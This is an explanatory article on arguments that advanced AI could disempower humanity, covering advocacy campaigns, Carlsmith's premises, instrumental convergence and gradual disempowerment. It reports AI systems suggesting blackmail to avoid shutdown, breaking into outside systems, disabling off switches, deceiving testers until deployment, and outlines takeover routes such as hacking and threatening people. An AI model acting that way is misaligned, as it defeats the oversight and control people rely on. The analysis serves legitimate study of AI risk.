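# Explaining AI-driven human disempowerment to non-specialists: arguments, framings and evidence of what persuades

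## The claim of AI disempowerment and the effort to explain it

AI disempowerment is a hypothetical outcome in which humanity permanently loses control of its future to advanced AI systems. Some researchers and campaigners consider it a serious possibility within years or decades. Since 2023 they have put growing effort into explaining it to people with no technical training, through open letters, a popular book, advertisements and online video. Critics consider the prospect speculative or the campaign harmful.

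### Terms

Public messages often conflate disempowerment with extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish them in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, which could happen while people go on living and even prospering. They place irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never restore a viable civilisation, between the two. "Existential risk" covers all three, since it means the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

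Disempowerment could happen without anyone dying. In a hypothetical state that draws nearly all its revenue from taxes on AI companies' profits, citizens might receive generous payments and live well. But the government would no longer need their labour, so it would have little incentive to keep them represented, and AI systems would make a growing share of the decisions about where money and resources go. This example condenses two scenarios from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which uses its title phrase for a step-by-step loss of human influence without a sudden takeover. The citizens would be disempowered in the strict sense only once they could no longer reverse the arrangement. The paper adds that the process could still end in extinction, for instance if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

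Disempowerment could result from misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users want, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down systems that act against their wishes. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarised by ASIS International, describes loss of control as a hypothesised case in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be very difficult or impossible. Neither cause is necessary for disempowerment. In the example of the tax-funded state, people could lose power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

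Superintelligence roughly means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but campaigners define it differently, and the differences matter for persuasion. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank, defines it by skill, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligent AI*, on the website of the British nonprofit ControlAI, defines it by power, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The second definition already contains much of the conclusion about disempowerment, because someone can accept that AI may soon outperform every human at most mental work without accepting that it will be more powerful than any state.

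"Disempowerment" has no fixed meaning in public use. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide for conversations with newcomers, uses it to describe the worry behind fears of unemployment, which is that people are losing meaningful control over their own lives. That concern is real, but it is very different from humanity as a whole permanently losing its future.

### The communicators and what they want

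The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned in 2023 from technical research towards policy and public communication, makes the most far-reaching demand. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers, but it also wants to reach the general public because it reasons that elected officials try to please their constituents. MIRI chose a blunt tone because it believes many people at other organisations agree with it in private but water down the message in public. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a member of its staff, rules out haggling and arguments that MIRI knows are weak, and says the institute is to ask only for what it thinks necessary.

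ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, first through national laws and then through agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. PauseAI, a grassroots movement, wants a treaty. Its 2024 proposal would stop the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). An international agency would approve large training runs. PauseAI's members also lobby and protest in person, and *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* lists a US-China treaty among their current requests.

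FLI called for a six-month pause in 2023 and a conditional prohibition in 2025. According to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, its February 2026 advertising campaign has a budget of up to $8 million, focuses on jobs, children and human dignity, and aims to build support for state and federal AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that combines research with advocacy, began with a statement that proposed no policy. By October 2026, CAIS staff were backing a campaign for a global slowdown through international agreements.

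Several of these efforts have the support of individual scientists who want somewhat different things. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who signed FLI's 2025 statement, stressed the need to learn how to design systems that cannot harm people and to give the public a stronger say. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, described the proposed prohibition as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

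Leaders of AI companies are warning about a technology they are building. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the CAIS statement. In June 2026 Anthropic supported having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). MIRI welcomed this as an opening for its campaign, though it wants a worldwide halt, which goes much further than an option to pause.

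### From elite institutions to mass audiences

For years, mainly specialists discussed the warning that AI could disempower humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups with the standard accounts of sudden AI takeover. Over the following decade, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved attention. The money created a pipeline into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a republished Washington Post report from April 2026.

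Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which cites Bostrom's book, made its case through a series of questions, from propaganda and the automation of jobs to whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization". It gathered 31,810 signatures, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley did not heed it.

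Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." It gives no mechanism, probability, date or policy, and it mentions extinction but not disempowerment. People who disagreed about almost everything else could therefore sign it, which suited its stated purpose of opening up discussion and making it common knowledge that many experts share the concern. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists, as well as the company heads. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

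Later statements spread the concern more widely. FLI's text of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The accompanying release lists economic displacement and disempowerment first among the dangers and extinction last. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions and religious groups endorsed along with FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI, calls for keeping humans in charge, which is close to a plain-language version of the disempowerment concern. ControlAI still puts extinction in its headline, however, so campaigners have not simply moved from extinction to control.

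Efforts to explain AI disempowerment turned to mass audiences in 2025. MIRI had begun planning a short book for general readers in 2024, and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Seven translations were on sale by mid-2026. *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which two MIRI staff appear, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days. MIRI considered this good for a documentary but still well short of a critical mass.

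Online video reaches far more people, provided that it is made with someone who already has an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 media projects, and an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported established creators on condition that 60% of their output in that period dealt with AI's effects on society. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours built its own audience instead, and one of its videos, on superintelligence, passed 10 million views. In October 2026 CAIS supported a campaign by creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers. That total counts people more than once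 if they follow several of the creators, and it does not measure how many people watched.

A video's view count measures attention, which depends on more than the argument, and does not show what viewers came to believe. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

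The largest reported audience figure is for a September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after about four months. He warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and the post passed 170 million views, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). RedState, a conservative outlet hostile to the campaign, also relayed a report that a communications firm with ties to MIRI had helped with the publicity. Coxon denied working with any third party.

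### Understanding, belief and support for a policy

Campaigners usually describe their work as a chain. In Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, the chain runs from awareness of the risk to genuine conviction, and from conviction to laws and treaties. MIRI's strategy rests on a similar idea, that policymakers will pass strong enough laws if and only if they come to understand the danger. But these are separate achievements, and evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for another:

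- *Understanding* the argument means being able to restate its premises and explain how they are supposed to lead to the conclusion.
- *Believing* the conclusion means thinking that AI really could disempower or kill humanity, with some degree of confidence.
- *Supporting* a policy means favouring a measure such as a treaty or a ban. Demanding it, by contacting a representative for example, takes more.

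People can have any of these without the others. Hank Green, the creator of *SciShow*, accepted ControlAI's sponsorship and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but still leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed FLI's call for a prohibition, citing chatbots that groom children and a flood of low-quality content made to sell advertising. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. A rise in support for regulation after FLI's advertisements about jobs and children would therefore not show that anyone had accepted, or even heard, the argument about disempowerment.

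ControlAI's own results don't show how much it changed people's minds. The organisation counts more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers from over 30,000 people, or about five messages each. This is real political action, but ControlAI may have convinced those people or just given already worried people a convenient way to contact lawmakers. It also reports that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be more receptive than the rest, and the briefing's effect can't be measured without a comparison group.

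### Opposing views

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, argues that money going to opposing AI camps has polarised policymakers at a time when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks argued that governments and companies have to deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

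Others suspect commercial motives. When the CAIS statement appeared, the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might end humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and some of the signatories sell it. Political groups with industry funding make a related charge, that safety campaigners promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of that company's safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but thinks that many of them risk being too cosy with AI companies. The suspicion has some force against executives who warn about AI while continuing to build it, but much less against groups that want to outlaw the companies' central project. In either case,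 a motive does not settle whether the warning is true. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported nearly the opposite complaint from critics in Silicon Valley and the White House, that "doomerism" will slow American innovation and hand the lead to China.

The most fundamental objection is that the whole case is speculative. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the entire species and think that such forecasts underrate the complexity of the real world. The newspaper cites no survey for "most", and an expert could reject imminent danger and still sign the CAIS statement. A commenter on MIRI's strategy objected that MIRI's arguments rely on analogy and yield no new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so nothing could refute them in time. Yudkowsky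 has answered this kind of criticism by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Another reader compared this to forecasting the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead, but a third replied that climate forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. That reply seems right, and it implies that a theory of AI catastrophe should yield some distinctive predictions that people could check, even if it can't predict everything along the way.

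The first commenter still put the chance of human extinction from AI at under 20%, so part of the disagreement is over how much confidence would justify shutting down a field. Sienicki and Sienicki take the danger seriously but concede that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. They argue that each step from a technical failure to a permanent loss of human influence needs its own evidence.

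## The technical argument about goal-directed systems

Most public warnings about AI disempowerment are short versions of a longer argument. The argument is that developers will probably build AI systems that plan towards goals, some of those goals will clash with what people want, and systems with such goals will have reason to take power from people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) divided this argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each. Philosophers have since attacked or defended nearly every step. Gradual disempowerment is a separate argument that reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system seeks power.

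### Goals and the means to reach them

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour people can predict well by assuming that it picks actions to bring about some outcome. The standard model is an agent that maximises expected value. It estimates how likely each available plan is to lead to each outcome, scores the outcomes by its own goal, and takes the plan with the highest average score:

expected value of a plan = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome under the plan × value of the outcome)

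A robot may disable its off switch even if survival is not part of its goal. As Stuart Russell has put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, with delivery scoring 1 and everything else scoring 0. If it sets off right away, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so the plan has an expected value of 0.9. If it disables its off switch first, the chance of failure falls to 1% and the expected value rises to 0.99, so the robot disables the switch.

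Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals favour the same means. Stephen Omohundro proposed a version in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012: some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means usually include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, gaining resources and improving one's own abilities. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the philosophical debate, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would still help it, since it could hire research assistants or pay for computing.

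This reasoning would fail if the coffee robot's goal included a penalty of more than 0.09 for tampering with the switch, because setting off directly would then be the better plan. Much of the dispute is over whether real systems will have such values, and whether those values will be strong enough to outweigh the benefit of tampering.

### A small calculation about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved theorems about agents that choose perfectly in simplified environments. In a small example in the same spirit, an agent has two possible actions. One shuts it down, which is a single end state. The other keeps three end states open, and the agent can later settle in whichever it likes best. If an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal draws a value for each end state, independently and from the same continuous distribution, each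 state has a one in four chance of being the best. The best state is therefore one of the three open ones three times in four. With 99 open states, it would be one of them 99 times in 100.

Turner and colleagues' own results rely on rearranging an agent's values among states, not on drawing values at random. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 4 and three other states at 3, 2 and 1. This agent prefers to shut down. But the same four values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent prefers to stay on. The theorems show that similar majorities exist in many environments where shutdown is a dead end. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding immediate death is best under most possible scoring rules, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real one.

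This proves that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without anything like a survival instinct, which answers critics who think the whole worry comes from projecting human drives onto machines. It doesn't prove that any trained neural network will resist shutdown, because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, trained networks rarely choose perfectly and developers try to give them good goals rather than random ones. Avoiding shutdown is also not the same as taking over. In the example, staying on harms nobody, and the idea that agents would go further and gather resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture in the paper.

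The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If the small example had nine such states instead of one, the best outcome would be a harmless one nine times in twelve. Yet offering agents many ways to be idle seems too easy a way to remove the danger, because a sensible agent would value all the idle states about equally. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and Thorstad is right that counting alone can't support the argument. The coffee robot is a better basis for it, because the robot avoids shutdown to pursue a particular goal that it can't achieve while switched off.

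Tarsney replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism with a more general model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In this model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything that another offers and more, an agent that maximises expected value can never do worse by taking it, whatever its goal. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases there may be no fact about which option gives more power.

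For example, suppose an agent has two options for influencing which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless should rule out the worthless one, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome should make that outcome more likely, which gives it an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting which option an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goal.

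The exception is near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any agent of this kind would value such power, unless it already expected to do very well or trying to gain the power required large sacrifices. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for systems with a good chance of dominating the world, and may predict little about systems that must coexist with many powerful rivals.

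### Where wrong goals could come from

Developers don't write a modern AI system's goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training technique, the system attempts a task, receives a reward signal, and is adjusted to earn more reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In *reward misspecification*, developers reward something other than what they want. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect them instead of trying to win. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right but the system learns a goal that only suits its training environment. Another system learned to pick up shields while collecting apples and avoiding monsters, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

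Testing may not reveal an AI system's bad goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition of the argument, meaning that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this and had a bad goal could have reason to behave well until developers deployed it. Carlsmith considers this possible but a fairly specific scenario, because the system would have to care about being deployed, gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for exactly this behaviour.

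Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a very intelligent system could still pursue a bad one. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals. These examples show that intelligence and harmful goals can go together, but not how often training will produce that combination. Bales and colleagues accept that the argument needs a closer look at the goals that future systems are likely to have.

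Thorstad's main objection is that the known examples of misalignment, which often come from very simple systems, involve errors far too small to support the argument. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires errors so large that a system would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of its goals. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave every living person tumours to run medical trials. When Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

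That exchange is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the older thought experiments assumed. It is much weaker evidence about conduct, because a model gives up nothing by answering well in conversation, while a long task may reward a shortcut. Other evidence on recent models is less reassuring, including the Anthropic blackmail experiment behind Drew Spartz's video and, in 2026, break-ins by several companies' models into real outside systems during security tests. Both suggest that current systems can pursue an objective past limits that people would want them to respect, but neither establishes that they have a lasting goal of gaining power.

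Whether AI systems are goal-directed depends partly on the software people build around them. Tarsney observed in June 2025 that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that developers can place them inside software that takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries it out and revises it as results come in. Such agents can replace human labour, so companies have a strong commercial reason to build them. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers could and should create advanced AI without goals of its own. That may be feasible, but companies would have to give up agents whenever agents were the more useful product.

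Some theorists go further and argue that any sufficiently advanced system must act as if it maximised expected value, because otherwise others could exploit its inconsistent choices. According to Bales and colleagues, recent critics have shown that the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected value is less direct. This criticism weakens the claim that goal-directed AI is inevitable, but it has little effect on Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that systems plan in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that includes the effects of gaining power.

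### From wanting power to taking it

Even a system with a bad goal might not try to disempower anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

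Tarsney replies that people who know nothing about an agent's values should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. On balance, such an agent would still lean towards power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be "more than enough to worry about". But this argument assumes ignorance, and developers know something about what they train. They can reward systems for respecting people and penalise them for grabbing power. The main question is whether that training produces a dependable aversion to taking power or only good behaviour under observation. Carlsmith thinks that strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a great deal.

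Philosophers also dispute whether individual means belong on the list. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. Drawing on Gallow's work, Thorstad argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation. These results weaken the general claim, but a particular system could be dangerous even if it were inclined to use only one or two of the means.

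A system that sought power would still need a way to get it. Carlsmith lists possible methods, including hacking, making or stealing money, renting computers to run more copies of itself, and paying, persuading or threatening people. This differs from an ordinary accident because a capable AI system might work to defeat every attempt to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. Humans could also lose control without any single system ruling the world. Humans collectively control the fate of chimpanzees, though no one person rules them, and many competing AI systems could leave humans in the same position.

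Humans would have advantages too. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, defenders would have AI of their own, and early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. Carlsmith notes that people have held back from human cloning and have used nuclear power less than they could have. But he points to climate change, which has continued to worsen more than thirty years after a scientific consensus began to form. Warnings may not lead to enough action when many actors profit from ignoring them and cautious ones fear falling behind.

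### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern what will happen by 2070. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve. | 65% | 65% |
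| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
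| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The original estimate roughly doubles, to about 10%, if a reader takes the first two premises for granted and multiplies only the other four.

The last premise is the least technical. Carlsmith's 5% doubt about it allows for the possibility that AI systems would create a good future without human control. He is concerned about disempowerment that nobody chose, and he accepts that people might one day rightly decide to share power with AI.

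Carlsmith discusses several reasons why multiplying the probabilities of many premises can mislead. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, even one that seems close to certain, so each added premise pushes the total down. Ten premises at 90% each yield only 35%. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple stage fallacy. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate later ones. In a world where misaligned AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards would clearly have failed, and total disempowerment should look more likely than it does today. Finally, catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive.

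All three problems would make 5% too low. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he already had the longer version in mind. Shorter arguments can also make the estimate too high by hiding how many separate things have to happen. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also worried that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it. The 5% is best read as a summary of one careful person's doubts about the premises rather than a measurement of the risk.

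### The route without a scheming agent

Kulveit and colleagues start by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%, so businesses have mostly had to hire people and sell to them. Even the worst governments of the past relied on human labour, which limited how far they could neglect their populations.

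AI that could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply would remove the need for people. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Workers and employers would have less reason to invest in skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement. At first, people might live as comfortably as the citizens of the tax-funded state, but in the more extreme version they would struggle to afford necessities.

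Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice disempowerment and still fail to stop it, because each institution can undermine the others' resistance. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, and the resulting policies would make them richer still.

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that this scenario is too one-sided, because it includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, and leaves out the social conflict that such a change would provoke. People also react to what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a widespread expectation of disempowerment could set off political movements long before AI was capable of it. The criticism is partly unfair, because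 Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, though they only describe how it could fail and don't show that it probably would. Jedlička expects conflict to make the future less predictable, but he doesn't show that people would win.

### What a listener has to accept

The argument about goal-directed systems depends on premises 1 to 5 and 9 below, and the argument about gradual disempowerment depends on premises 1 and 6 to 9. The list simplifies both arguments. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

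1. AI systems will outperform the best humans at most of the work that gives people power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Developers will build and deploy systems that plan towards goals.
3. Some of those systems will have goals that clash badly with what people want, and developers will fail to find or fix the problem in time.
4. Those systems will seek power over people, and nothing else they value will stop them short of disempowering humanity.
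5. They will succeed, and people will have no way to regain control.
6. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI in nearly every important role.
7. Institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, and will serve them much less once that dependence ends.
8. People will fail to organise effective resistance while they still can.
9. A permanent and unchosen loss of human control would be a catastrophe, even if people survived it.

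## Short versions of the argument and what they leave out

Campaigners often have only a few minutes, or a few sentences, to explain an argument that Carlsmith made in a long report. Several writers have published short versions for newcomers, ranging from 36 to about 8,000 words.

The shortest comes from the Center for AI Safety, in its guide to conversations about AI risk. It has two sentences: many experts believe that people will soon create AI far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that people won't be able to control it. *KISS AI Safety* (2026), which takes its name from the engineering maxim "Keep It Simple, Stupid", proposes a pitch of four sentences. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, spends about 2,500 words defending four claims that also work as a summary on their own. (Linch is the name under which Linchuan Zhang writes.)

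*The Basic Case For Doom* also has four premises. Its author thinks that Yudkowsky's parables and metaphors tend to obscure a straightforward argument. The longest version is *Deadly by Default*, a primer by Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but gives a personal view. Sabien wanted a smart high-school student to be able to follow it, and estimates that it takes 25 to 45 minutes to read.

### Two versions, premise by premise

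The argument about goal-directed systems needs premises 1 to 5 and 9 in the list above. The pitch in *KISS AI Safety* states parts of two of them and leaves the listener to supply the rest:

| Sentence, in paraphrase | What it covers | What the listener has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people. | Part of premise 1, that AI will outperform the best humans at work that brings power | The companies will succeed. |
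| Nobody understands how these machines work. | Part of premise 3, that developers will fail to find or fix bad goals in time | The machines plan towards goals (premise 2). |
| The evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate. | Part of premise 3, that some systems will have goals that clash badly with what people want | The bad behaviour comes from such goals and will persist in more capable systems. |
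| If that stays true, people will lose control of their future or all die. | The conclusion | The machines will seek power over people (premise 4) and get it (premise 5). |

The pitch doesn't explain why a machine would try to take control. The word "lie" makes this easy to miss, because people usually assume a liar wants something. But a chatbot can produce a false statement without any plan, and even deliberate deception in a test doesn't show that a system wants power.

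The essay relies on an "ancient intuition" that people may lose control of something they made more powerful than themselves. The intuition may well be sound, but it is very close to the conclusion. Listeners who already share it hardly need the argument, which gives everyone else no reason to adopt it. The Center for AI Safety's two sentences have the same problem. They rest premise 1 on expert opinion, and their description of future AI as "more powerful than humans" assumes much of the answer, as does ControlAI's definition of superintelligence.

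Linch's four claims preserve more of the argument:

| Claim, in paraphrase | What it covers | What the listener has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The largest technology companies are building AI that will surpass humans at almost every task of economic or military importance. | Premise 1 | Nothing |
| Many of these systems will seek goals and act in the real world. | Premise 2 | Nothing |
| Developers can't specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do. They can only shape them and hope. | Part of premise 3, that developers may fail to find or fix bad goals | Some of the goals will clash badly with what people want. |
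| This can all end very badly. | The conclusion, as a possibility | The systems will seek power over people (premise 4) and get it (premise 5). |

The last claim is hard to deny because it is only that things *can* end badly, which is true of most large undertakings. A listener learns little from it about how worried to be.

The full essay does discuss why AI might harm people. An AI system might attack first, to stop humans from interfering with it or building a rival, or it might destroy them as a side effect of reshaping the world for its own purposes. But Linch is inconsistent about how far the system's goals would have to differ from human ones, describing them as "at least somewhat different" in one place, "different enough" in another, and only "slightly different" near the end. Thorstad's imaginary system that slightly overvalues green tea also has goals slightly different from human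 ones, and it is harmless.

A slight difference becomes catastrophic only if the system pursues its goals to an extreme. *The Basic Case For Doom* states this assumption openly when it argues that most goals, taken to the limit, leave no room for people. Sabien devotes a section to it and concedes that an AI system might know when to stop, since training resembles evolution more than design and evolved creatures such as humans often settle for good enough. But Sabien worries that developers couldn't distinguish such a system from one that only acts that way during training. This is a good reason not to rule out the danger, but a weaker reason to expect it. Sabien also guesses that, among all possible systems, relentless ones far outnumber those that know when to stop. That guess has the same weakness as counting end states in the shutdown example, because developers don't pick a system at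 random.

Sabien's primer also leaves a gap in premise 5, that the systems will succeed. It argues that a smarter opponent always wins if the difference in intelligence is big enough, as humans always win against beetles. One reader compared this to saying that you can get rich by making a smooth enough rock, since at some point the smoothness would require a breakthrough in materials science. That is true but useless, and the primer's claim is not much more useful without a reason to think AI will get that far ahead. The reader believed that it could, but pointed out that the primer never argues for it.

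*The Basic Case For Doom* is the only one of these versions that attaches probabilities to its premises. It gives 50% to superintelligence within the next decade, 60% to its having long-term goals, 30% to a failure to align those goals with human ones, and 70% to a misaligned system killing everyone or doing something similarly bad. Multiplied together, these come to about 6%. The 50% covers only the next decade, while the essay's conclusion covers the next few decades, so on its own assumptions the figure should be somewhat higher. Unlike the other versions, this one shows newcomers that a person can think AI probably won't kill everyone and still consider the risk far too high.

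A reader can also find every premise in these short versions plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. Linch asks whether any of the points seem implausible, and *The Basic Case For Doom* asks whether any seem ridiculous. Someone could honestly answer no while giving each of four premises a 50% chance, and the chance that all four were true would be only one in sixteen.

Gradual disempowerment is almost entirely missing from the short versions. *KISS AI Safety* mentions losing control of the future, but only as something deceptive machines would cause. Sabien comes closest to premise 6, that competition will push people to hand over important roles, by arguing that people will stop insisting on understanding an AI system's advice once they see rivals getting rich by following it blindly. Premises 7 and 8, about why institutions serve people and why resistance might fail, don't appear.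 Lack of space can't fully explain this, since premise 7 fits into a sentence: a government that no longer needs its citizens as workers, soldiers or taxpayers has less reason to look after them.

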